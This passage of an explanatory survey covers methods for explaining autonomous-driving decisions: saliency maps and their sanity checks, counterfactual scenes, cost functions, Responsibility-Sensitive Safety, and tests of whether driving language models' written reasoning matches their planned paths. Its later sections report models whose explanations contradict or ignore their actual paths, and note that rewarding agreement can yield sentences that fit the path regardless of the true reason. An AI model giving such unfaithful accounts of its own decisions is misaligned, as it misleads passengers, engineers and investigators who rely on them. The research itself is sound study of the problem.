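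The gradient can miss the main cause of a decision when the score has reached its maximum. Suppose a network computes its braking score as the smaller of 1 and 2x, where x runs from 0 (no pedestrian visible) to 1 (pedestrian fully visible). At x = 1 the score is 1, and it stays at 1 if x falls slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, and the map leaves the pedestrian dark. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradients on the way from a baseline image x₀, often a black one, to the real image:

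E(x) = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1, so the pedestrian receives credit for the whole score. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black car receives almost no credit, because its pixels barely differ from x₀.

Grad-CAM uses a later stage of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid Aₖ by the average gradient of the score over that grid, adds the grids up and keeps only the positive values:

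M = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ), where αₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ

The resulting map is blurred, so it can show that the area around a pedestrian raised the braking score, but not whether the pedestrian or the kerb beside them did.

Researchers began applying such methods to driving networks about a decade ago. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) cites 2017 work by Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues that set out to explain how a trained network steered a car. One purpose was to catch networks that rely on the background instead of the lane markings. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) still uses saliency maps in this way, to compare a steering network before and after its developers adapted it to left-hand traffic.

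Newer planners output a whole path, so the engineer has to choose which number to explain. In the same scene, a map of the inputs that influenced the car's planned sideways position in two seconds can differ from a map for its planned speed at that moment.

### Testing whether a map reflects the model

A saliency map that highlights the pedestrian and the car ahead looks right to most people, but they may be judging it by what matters in the scene rather than by what the network used. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output and drawing a new map at each step. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that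 explains the trained network should change substantially.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the first test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image.

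The signs of the Integrated Gradients values changed almost at once, so pixels that had counted for a classification could now count against it. But the maps still showed the outline of the bird in the original photograph, so an engineer who only looked at them could have mistaken a scrambled network for a working one.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed on tasks built with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Passing does not prove that a map is right, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a minimum requirement for every explanation method.

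These experiments used image classifiers, whose task is simpler than driving. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) scrambled object detectors, the type of network that locates pedestrians in a modular driving system. The maps for one of the detectors failed. A method that works on one network may therefore not work on another.

Some recent work on driving still relies on inspecting the maps by eye. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients maps for two driving models across seven camera views. Both models' maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near a crossing, and one model's maps are more concentrated on such objects. The paper presents this as a qualitative difference. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the outlines in such maps can remain even when the network has lost everything it learned.

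Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, used a more demanding check on three end-to-end planners. They divided the images from six cameras into small regions and searched for those that mattered most to the planned path. A region ranked highly if the planner produced nearly the same path when given little else, and a very different path without it. The researchers then removed regions in order of rank and measured how close the planned path stayed to the original. For one planner, UniAD, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.154, against 0.340 for an older method that hides regions at random. Part of this advantage is built in, because the search optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. Blanking out regions also creates images unlike any in the planner's training data, so the path may change partly because of the blanks themselves.

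Yang and colleagues also tested whether the maps could warn of bad plans. When they compared a plan that would have hit something in the recorded scene with one that would not, three statistics from the maps ranked the colliding plan as riskier about 77 per cent of the time. Counts of the objects in the scene and measures of their spread did so only 55 to 64 per cent of the time. The maps therefore contain information about the planner. They took between three and 21 minutes per scene to compute, which is too slow to warn a driver, but an engineer can use them to choose which recordings to study.

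The most direct check is to change something inside the network and see whether the driving changes. Motzkus and Bernhard did this with GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths and picks the best. They trained another network to rewrite the planner's internal numbers as a combination of 256 features, and tried to label each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most. One feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene it was strongly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on, so a map of what the network had detected would have suggested the wrong reason for the decision.

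When the researchers switched off three features that harmed the planner's scores, its overall result on a driving benchmark rose from 0.50 to 0.59. The planner had scored 0.52 before they added the extra network. With the features off, it kept to the drivable area more often and caused fewer collisions, but made less progress along the route. This is good evidence that the features affect the driving. It is weaker evidence about whether people can understand them, since the researchers chose the three for their effect on the scores and not for their meaning.

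The same study found two faults that a person would be unlikely to notice from the car's behaviour. In one planner, features for "car ahead" influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights in the training data. A map highlighting the car ahead would have correctly shown which pixels affected the score, but not that the planner was using them for the wrong reason. In another planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image made no difference to the features, so any explanation that mentioned a vehicle approaching from behind would have been false.

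Maps that highlight pixels also have difficulty showing the effect of something's absence. According to Motzkus and Bernhard, GTRS gives its highest score for obeying traffic lights when the scene has no traffic light, so there are no traffic-light pixels to highlight.

### Changing the scene until the decision changes

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to differ. It therefore shows whether a traffic light's colour or its position mattered, which a map that marks the light does not. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the typical question: how could the scene change so that the vehicle keeps driving instead of stopping?

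Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, answer it with generated images. Their method first describes a photograph as up to 40 "blobs", which roughly correspond to objects. Each has a position, a size, a shape and a style, which covers details such as colour and lit brake lights. A generator turns this description back into an image, and the method adjusts the blobs until the image resembles the original. It then searches for a new description *z* that minimises

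L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ L_dist(z, z₀)

Here G is the generator, M is the model under study, y is the decision the engineer wants to see, and z₀ describes the original scene. The first term is small when the model makes decision y. The second is the sum of the absolute changes to all the blobs, weighted by λ. Penalizing absolute changes tends to make the method alter a few objects and leave the rest alone. An engineer can also restrict the changes to one car, or to positions only.

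In one scene, the model judged that the car could go left. OCTET reversed this judgment by moving the cars parked on the left closer, and could also reverse it by adding a double line to the road. OCTET also exposed a possible fault in the model, which did not choose to stop behind a car whose brake lights seemed to be on, but did when OCTET added a second vehicle with lit brake lights. Zemni and colleagues called this unexpected and worth investigating. They also planted a fault in a model that judged whether the car could turn right, so that cars on the left affected its answer. Of 20 people who saw the counterfactual images, 13 mentioned the left side when they described the model, compared with none of 20 others.

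These results come from a classifier that judged whether the car could move forward, stop or turn. It did not plan a path, so the experiments do not show how well the method would explain a complete driving system. The method also explains the decision using a regenerated image, not the original photograph. If the generator leaves out a small traffic sign that the model had responded to, the counterfactual cannot reveal the sign's effect.

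A counterfactual can be true and still explain very little. A network may change its decision after changes to many pixels that are too small for a person to see. The statement "with these pixel values, the car would not have stopped" would then be correct, but nobody could learn from it what the network responds to. OCTET avoids most such cases by changing whole objects, but it can still produce a scene that could not occur. It might move a parked car to a spot that no driver could have reached in time, or leave the brake lights on while the car pulls away. With a low enough λ, the method finds a counterfactual for almost any image, so finding one is little evidence that the counterfactual is good.

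Other counterfactuals are plausible but useless to the person who asked. "If the road had been empty, the car would not have braked" is true of nearly every braking manoeuvre. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says a good counterfactual should be actionable, meaning it identifies something the user could change. This criterion suits a courier who can deliver earlier next time better than a pedestrian whom a car has hit. Telling the pedestrian that the car would have stopped if they had worn a lighter coat could shift the blame to them, although the same statement may identify a real defect in the perception software that an engineer should fix.

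Researchers have tried to keep the changes realistic by altering how a road user behaves instead of how the image looks. *CounterScene* (2026) starts from a safe scene, identifies the one road user whose behaviour keeps it safe, and reduces the distance and time that this road user leaves. For example, a driver who had yielded at a junction might now drive on. A separate traffic model keeps all the vehicles' movements realistic. The main purpose is to produce dangerous situations for testing, but the method also shows whose caution the safe outcome depended on.

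### Simulating what other road users might have done

A single counterfactual shows that one change would have been enough to change the decision, but not which of several possible causes mattered most. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that compares many alternatives. In its main example, an automated car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why.

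CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed. The other vehicle may turn right, continue straight or slow down, and the automated car plans its response each time. The method then compares the simulations in which the car changed lanes with those in which it did not.

One comparison identifies the purpose of the manoeuvre. If the car reaches its destination in 30 seconds on average when it changes lanes and in 36 seconds when it stays, and comfort and collisions hardly differ, the explanation is that changing lanes saves time. A second comparison identifies which behaviour of other road users led to the manoeuvre. CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from facts such as "vehicle 1 is slowing down", and presents the facts with the largest weights as the causes. In the example, CEMA's explanation was that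 the car would reach its goal sooner by changing lanes because vehicle 1 would be slower, and that vehicle 1 would slow down to turn right.

In four scenarios, these answers agreed with explanations that experts had written earlier. They stayed much the same when the researchers added vehicles, up to 20 in one scenario, or made predictions of other drivers' behaviour less certain. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. The planner, IGP2, already models the goals of other drivers and uses a few readable rewards, such as travel time and acceleration. CEMA also used the planner's own predictions for its simulations. With an end-to-end driving model, it would need a separate traffic simulation accurate enough to trust.

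The simulated car also had the exact position and speed of every vehicle. CEMA therefore could not trace a decision to a perception error, such as the software mistaking a shadow for a lorry, which is the kind of explanation an investigator may need most. If the recorded scene contains a lorry that was never there, the simulations will contain it too, and CEMA could correctly name it as the cause of the planner's decision without showing that it did not exist.

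Someone could also ask the driving model what it would have done. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) puts such questions to models that process images and language, such as whether the car could have kept going without steering if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards it. The model must answer yes or no and give the path it would drive, so a tester can check whether the two agree.

### Costs and ranked rules

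If people write the planner's reasons down in advance, nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Many planners choose the path with the lowest total cost, much as a route optimiser does:

J = Σ wₖcₖ

Each cₖ measures something undesirable, such as delay or hard braking, and each weight wₖ sets how much it counts. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and a planner gives 1 penalty point for each second of delay, 2 for each m/s² of braking and 10 for each percentage point of collision risk. Keeping the same speed carries a 2 per cent risk, which adds up to 20 points. Braking at 2 m/s² gets 4 points for the braking, 3 for the resulting three-second delay and 1 for the remaining 0.1 per cent risk, a total of 8. The car slows down because braking has the lower total, and the breakdown makes it clear that the difference in collision risk is the reason.

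The calculation also shows the developers' value judgement about how much risk should count. If they had set the penalty at only 2 points per percentage point of risk, the total would have been 4 points for keeping the same speed and 7.2 for braking, and the car would have driven on. A regulator or a court can question that weight, which would be much harder if it were spread across millions of learned numbers. But the risk of 2 per cent probably comes from a prediction network, and the calculation does not explain how the network arrived at it.

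A weighted sum allows enough small benefits to outweigh a serious harm. Developers can prevent this by ranking the rules, so that the planner considers a lower rule only when the paths are equal on all the higher ones. For example, avoiding collisions could come first, then obeying road markings, then making progress. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry would wait, because crossing a solid line breaks a higher rule than standing still does. The ranking fully explains the wait, but a strict ranking would also keep the car there all day to avoid crossing the line by a few centimetres. Under German law, the vehicle asks a technical supervisor in this situation.

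### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the best-known set of readable driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving systems. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS breaks safety down into conditions that software can check, rather than setting out how to drive. A mathematical proof shows that a car that meets these conditions will avoid collisions, as long as its assumptions hold.

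The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be large enough that they still don't touch:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the response time. During the response time, the car behind accelerates by at most a, and it then brakes by at least b. The car in front brakes by at most B.

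Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a minimum braking of 4 m/s² and a maximum braking of 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind travels 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it accelerates. It is then moving at 21 m/s and needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The car in front stops within 20²/16, or 25 metres. The required gap is

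10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

or about 40.4 metres. If the actual gap is 35 metres, it is too short by 5.4 metres, and the rule requires the car behind to brake. This explains the braking in full, and an engineer can check it with a pocket calculator.

The formula also provides counterfactuals without generated images. The car would not have had to brake if the gap had been 41 metres. It also would not have had to brake if it had been travelling at 19 m/s, because the required gap at that speed is only 34.75 metres. Both statements are physically plausible, and the second involves something the developers can change.

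But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the developers assume that the car behind will brake by at least 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 22 metres, and a gap of 35 metres no longer explains the braking. On a wet road, a car with worn tyres may not reach even 4 m/s². Someone still has to justify the assumed values, even though the formula makes them explicit.

It also assumes that the measured gap and speeds are correct. Suppose the true gap is 45 metres, but the perception software measures 35. The car brakes, and its record shows that it applied the rule correctly, because 35 is less than 40.4. The real cause is the ten-metre measurement error, which the rule cannot detect. It is more dangerous if the true gap is 35 metres and the software measures 45, because the car then keeps its speed and its record wrongly indicates that this was safe.

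An error in speed can do similar damage. If the car in front is moving at 15 m/s and the software estimates its speed as 20 m/s, the gap actually required is about 51.3 metres. The automated car would treat a gap of 45 metres as safe, although it is more than six metres too short. Because the rule's inputs contain the mistake, an investigator needs the original sensor data or another measurement of the same scene to find it.

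*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars which follow RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. This proof has the same limit, because it covers a model of the cars' motion and leaves out cameras that fail to detect a motorcycle and drivers who ignore the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a set of rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car in traffic followed them, but most cars on the road have human drivers who do not know about RSS.

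### Readable models or end-to-end driving

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known case for building readable models from the start. Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model. People who rely on the explanation can't tell when it is wrong. In her view, developers should therefore use a model that people can read directly, and should not assume that it will be less accurate.

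The experiments on attribution maps support her first point, since some maps barely depended on the network they were meant to explain. Her second point is harder to apply to driving. A readable model works best when each input already has a meaning, such as a person's age or the gap to the car in front. A camera supplies millions of brightness values, and nobody has written a readable rule that reliably recognises a pedestrian from them, so a network has to identify the objects before a rule can use them.

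Supporters of end-to-end driving models object to that step in particular. A list of objects may omit that a pedestrian is looking at her phone, while a network that plans directly from the images could learn to slow down for her. This is a good reason to expect better driving, but it does not make the network's decisions easier to explain. Motzkus and Bernhard, who work on making such models readable, consider it generally infeasible to give every internal feature a clear meaning.

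Developers can also keep some parts of a learned planner readable. GTRS predicts separate scores for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other aspects of a path, whereas iPad focuses on one overall score. Motzkus and Bernhard found GTRS easier to inspect for that reason. An engineer can see that the planner rejected a path because of its collision score, but not always why the network gave it that score.

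Rudin's argument is strongest for the final decision to brake or steer, where the inputs have meanings and the rules are short, and weakest for perception. This favours hybrids, in which a learned planner proposes a path and a readable check decides whether the car may follow it. Suppose the planner proposes to continue at 20 m/s, 35 metres behind another car. The check calculates that the gap must be at least 40.4 metres, so it rejects the proposal and makes the car brake. Waymo's validation layer has a similar role, but it is partly learned and so not fully readable.

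The check explains its refusals very well, but it explains little else about the trip. When it accepts a path, it shows only that the path broke none of its rules. It can't explain why the car takes a strange but permitted detour or crawls along an empty street, because those choices come from the learned planner. Frequent refusals show developers that the planner has a problem, but not what the problem is.

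A hybrid's safety also depends on the information its check receives. If the planner and the check use the same list of objects, both will miss a pedestrian who isn't on it. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the check its own sensor data, for example by letting a radar measurement of the gap overrule the camera's. In Tempe, a check that relied on the test vehicle's faulty predictions of the woman's path would probably have let the car drive on until it was too late to stop.

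## Driving models that explain themselves in words

A language model can write an explanation, such as "slowing because a cyclist is merging", for any manoeuvre, including those that a readable check leaves unexplained. It writes a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation based on the camera images and the text so far. It learned which continuations are likely from sentences that people or other language models wrote about recorded driving. The explanation will therefore usually sound like a good driver's reason, even if something else made the car slow down.

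### Captions learned from human explanations

One design adds a captioning network to a network that already drives. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) introduced this design along with BDD-X, a dataset of dashboard-camera clips of about 40 seconds from cars with human drivers. According to *X-Blocks* (2026), annotators described what each car did and added a justification. The version of BDD-X used in that study contains 16,392 such explanations. The annotators worked from the video, so even the training examples are an onlooker's account of why the driver acted.

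The driving network computes an attention map, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that may influence its output. The captioning network then turns the video into a sentence. To keep the sentence close to the driving decision, the researchers aligned the two networks in one of two ways, which *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) sets out. Under strong alignment, both networks use the same map. Under weak alignment, the captioning network has its own map, and training penalises the difference between the two, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

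D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the driving network's attention on region i, and qᵢ is the captioning network's share. If the driving network puts 80 per cent of its attention on a cyclist and 20 per cent on a parked van, while the captioning network splits its attention equally between the two, D is about 0.19. D is zero when the shares match.

Alignment makes the caption less likely to cite something the driving network ignored. But the two networks can still use the same region differently. For example, the caption may mention the cyclist while the driving network responds to the kerb beside her. In this design, the caption can't influence the vehicle's path, because the captioning network sends nothing back to the driving network. A later dataset, BDD-OIA, took complicated scenes from BDD-X and added explanations that name the objects behind each decision, according to *Explainable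 AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024).

### Answers to questions about the scene

Other models answer questions, such as which object matters most or what the car should do next. DriveLM is both a widely used dataset for training them and a model trained on that dataset. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, describe the dataset as human-written questions and answers about nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The questions run from perception through prediction to planning, so an answer about where a cyclist is can support a later answer about whether to slow down.

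The recordings are mostly uneventful. Xie and colleagues found that about 78.6 per cent of the answers about the car's own future movement were "going straight", so a model that always gave this answer would be right that often without using the images.

Whether an answer can affect the driving depends on how developers connect the language model to the planner. A model that only answers a passenger's questions has no link to the steering. OmniDrive produces answers and a path, but its planner does not receive the generated text. ORION goes through a series of questions and answers before producing a path, and its planner receives a learned embedding from the language model instead of the words.

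Good answers about a scene are also weak evidence of how the planner works, because the planner may not use the same facts. Cosmos-Reason, the language model inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, scored 66.2 per cent on LingoQA, against 59.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4V, but LingoQA tests only how well a model answers questions about driving scenes.

### Reasoning written before the path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it turns images and text into driving commands or a path. It writes out its reasoning before producing either. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on recordings drawn from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, and on 700,000 video segments with written reasons.

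*Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA produced these reasons. Annotators first watched the two seconds before a decision and listed what could have influenced it. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence that used only causes from their list. This order kept them from citing, for example, a pedestrian who appeared after the driver had braked. NVIDIA reported that humans checked about a tenth of the data and that language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. The language models were also given the driver's later path. The training sentences were therefore written by people and models that knew what the driver did next, whereas the finished model has to write its sentence before it has a path.

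In this design, the words can influence the path, though the path generator also uses the images. Writing 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning took 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds of delay.

Training on reasons improved the planned paths. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six paths from a small Alpamayo-R1 model was on average 0.868 metres from the path the human driver took, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained only on paths. But a third model, which learned to name simple actions such as "steer left" without giving reasons, reached 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement was possible without training on reasons.

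### What a faithful sentence has to predict

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Reasoning can have either property without the other. For example, a sentence that helps during training may have little to do with a particular decision on the road.

An explanation can be tested for faithfulness when it leads to predictions. If the car is slowing because a cyclist is merging, erasing the cyclist from the images should change both the explanation and the path. If the explanation helps determine the path, replacing it with "keeping speed because the road is clear" should also change the path, even with the same images. The path that came with the original explanation should slow the car.

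Replacing the words in a BDD-X caption would never change how the car drives, because the caption has no connection to the controls. A caption saying that the car braked for a cyclist could still be true, since the cyclist may have caused both the braking and the caption. To check whether a caption names the right cause, editing the scene is a better test than editing the words.

Suppose a planner has learned a shortcut. It assumes that the car's recent acceleration *a* will continue for two more seconds, so from a current speed v₀ it plans a speed of

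v = v₀ + 2a

The car is travelling at 10 m/s and has been slowing by 1 m/s² for a speed bump, so the planned speed is 8 m/s. At that moment a cyclist merges ahead, and the language model mentions her. A tester then makes one change at a time:

| Change | Sentence | Planned speed after two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Slowing because a cyclist is merging" | 8 m/s |
| Erase the cyclist from the images | "Slowing for a speed bump" | 8 m/s |
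| Replace the sentence | "Keeping speed because the road is clear" | 8 m/s |
| Set the recent acceleration to zero | "Slowing because a cyclist is merging" | 10 m/s |

In the first row, the cyclist had no effect on the car's speed, but a passenger would have no cause to doubt the explanation, since the cyclist is real, the reason is plausible and the car does what the sentence states. This is dangerous because, as the last row shows, the car would have continued towards her at the same speed if it had not already been slowing.

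### Removing the images

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark called DriveBench to test whether models' answers about driving depend on the images. It has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 models, including two built for driving, on clean images, completely black images, and images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera. The language model GPT-3.5 graded the answers and explanations out of 100.

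Replacing clean images with black ones lowered GPT-4o's score on planning questions only from 75.75 to 73.21, and the DriveLM model's from 68.71 to 65.24. Both could still write sensible advice without seeing the road, probably because much driving advice, such as keeping a safe distance, suits almost any road. The questions also named the camera and the position of an object in its image, which gave the models hints.

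GPT-4o did about as well without images as with them (59.5 and 59.0 per cent) on multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving. Only the chosen answer counted on these questions, so graders' generosity towards fluent explanations can't account for that result. Some models clearly used the images for some tasks. Without them, the largest Qwen2-VL model dropped from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions, and DriveLM's graded score on prediction questions fell from 44.33 to 4.70. An unchanged average doesn't prove that a model ignored the images, because it can get different questions right with and without them. But it does mean that the score can't be used as evidence that the explanations describe the scene.

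DriveBench measured only the models' answers, but Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) also tested the paths that models planned in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They built a dataset of about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and had GPT-4.1 write reasons for the human driver's path. They then trained versions of the same model with different information removed. The scores below, out of 100, rate the planned paths over three seconds. In the simulation, other road users repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

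| Information the model had | Score on recorded drives | Score in simulation | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, recent motion and route, with written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, recent motion and route, without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Recent motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images only, with written reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

A model without images or reasoning did about as well as the full model, much like the planner in the example that continued the car's recent motion. Song and colleagues concluded that training had turned the reasoning into a by-product of planning. The result also reveals a weakness in the test, because a car's speed and route predict most of what a human driver will do over three seconds, and a model can therefore score well without learning to respond to a cyclist. In a test with more sudden hazards,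 the images and the reasoning would have more chance to affect the score.

### Changing the words

Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model finish its plan. The score on recorded drives fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This supports their conclusion, but an average score can hide changes in individual paths if some improve while others get worse.

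Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, avoided this problem by comparing each new path directly with the model's original path. Even a harmless change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If a contradictory sentence shifts the path by 0.7 metres and a paraphrase shifts it by 0.1, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres of the shift. The researchers also blanked the cameras to see how far each path would move.

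| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten to contradict the original | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 m | 0.196 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | 0.178 m | −0.018 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 3.28 m |

The figures for AutoVLA and ORION come from DriveLM scenes, and those for the Alpamayo models come from NVIDIA's own recordings. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did. For ORION, a contradictory decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Reading either model's reasoning therefore reveals little about what determined the path.

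Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning more consistently. Deleting its reasoning hardly changed the path, which suggests that the images and recent motion were usually enough to produce the same plan. A contradictory sentence moved the path by 0.639 metres on average and its endpoint by about 2.1 metres. Manalu and colleagues call this effect weak because it is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking every camera is an extreme change, and a two-metre shift can determine whether a car hits a cyclist. The result is evidence against the view that written reasoning is always a by-product, although its influence can also be a hazard if the reasoning is wrong.

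A realistic aim is for the planner to take the manoeuvre from the words and the distances from the images. A planner that received only "Yield to the cyclist" could not place the car safely, because the sentence doesn't include her distance from the car.

### Comparing the words with the path

The simplest test, which needs no edits, uses a program to check whether the planned path matches the text, for example whether the planned speed falls when the text includes "slow down". NVIDIA used such a check when it trained Alpamayo-R1 with reinforcement learning. The program converted each path into simple actions and gave a reward of 1 if both the steering and the speed matched the text, and 0 otherwise.

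| Training of the 0.5-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1 | Grade for reasoning (out of 5) | Agreement between text and path |
|---|---|---|
| Copying examples | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Added reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Added rewards for good reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Added rewards for good reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 |

Rewarding only better reasoning produced explanations that another language model rated more highly but that matched the path less often. The reward for agreement corrected this. A score of 0.85 is still limited evidence of faithfulness, because the model was rewarded for this agreement and can earn the reward by learning to write sentences that fit the path it is about to take, whatever the reason for that path.

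Manalu and colleagues found that the text and the planned path agreed much less often in two larger models from NVIDIA, Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1, than in AutoVLA. They took the scenes where the text described a planned move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the half expected by chance.

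These results don't directly contradict NVIDIA's. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 model they tested had not been trained with reinforcement learning, although Alpamayo-1.5 had. Their measure may also be too strict for small manoeuvres. In NVIDIA's training data, a "nudge" is a brief sideways movement around an obstacle, and the car may then return to the middle of its lane. A path can therefore go right as announced and still end slightly to the left, especially on a bend. A fairer test would look at the whole movement relative to the lane. The coin-toss result is a reason to distrust these models' statements about direction, but it probably overstates how often they are wrong.

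Song and colleagues produced clearer contradictions by falsifying the car's recent motion. They mirrored its past sideways movement, so that a merge from the left appeared to come from the right, but did not change the images. In every case they inspected for one of their models, the text gave correct reasons for moving in one direction while the path went in the other. The text was based on the images, and the path's direction on the false history.

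They also added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. At 10 m/s, this would move a car three metres sideways in three seconds if the planner treated it as real. The endpoints of the model's paths moved 2.17 times as far as this calculation predicts. GPT-4o, which they had not trained for driving, moved its endpoints 1.35 times as far. Both models overreacted to information that the images contradicted, although some reaction is reasonable because a planner needs to know the car's speed.

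### Erasing the stated cause

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the object named in a model's explanation mattered. They erased the object, such as a truck or pedestrian, from the images along with its shadows and reflections, then ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA.

The new explanations consistently left out the erased object. This is better than the DriveBench results would suggest, and shows that these models' explanations depend on the images. However, the planned paths did not always change to match the explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the researchers removed the truck, its explanation changed to a nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

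### Training for more than agreement

The researchers behind the Pinocchio project, Foutter and colleagues, argue that comparing the decision with the path leaves too much unchecked. A model could describe a cyclist who isn't there, give a reason that doesn't follow from the description, and still slow down as announced. They therefore divided the explanation into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and checked five links between these parts, the images and the path. An explanation passes only if every link holds:

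F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

Each R is 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a language model, Pinocchio, to judge this consistency, and used its judgements as rewards for a driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 27.7 per cent of explanations passed all five checks before reinforcement learning. The share rose to 43.4 per cent with rewards for accurate paths alone, and to 61.4 per cent when the researchers added Pinocchio's rewards. With the added rewards, the average distance from the human driver's path was 4.32 metres, slightly worse than the 4.17 metres with accuracy rewards alone.

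The improvement is substantial, but Google's Gemini both supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and graded the final explanations. The driving model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes from those labels. On a sample of 100 explanations, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human judges between 87 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the reasoning.

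They then inserted hazards such as fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded consistently in 7.6 per cent of cases, against 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too few to establish that one model is better. In one scene with an inserted cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text in which the car would yield, but a path in which it steered without slowing down. None of the models had trained on such artificial images, which may explain part of the poor performance.

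### Research models and vehicles on the road

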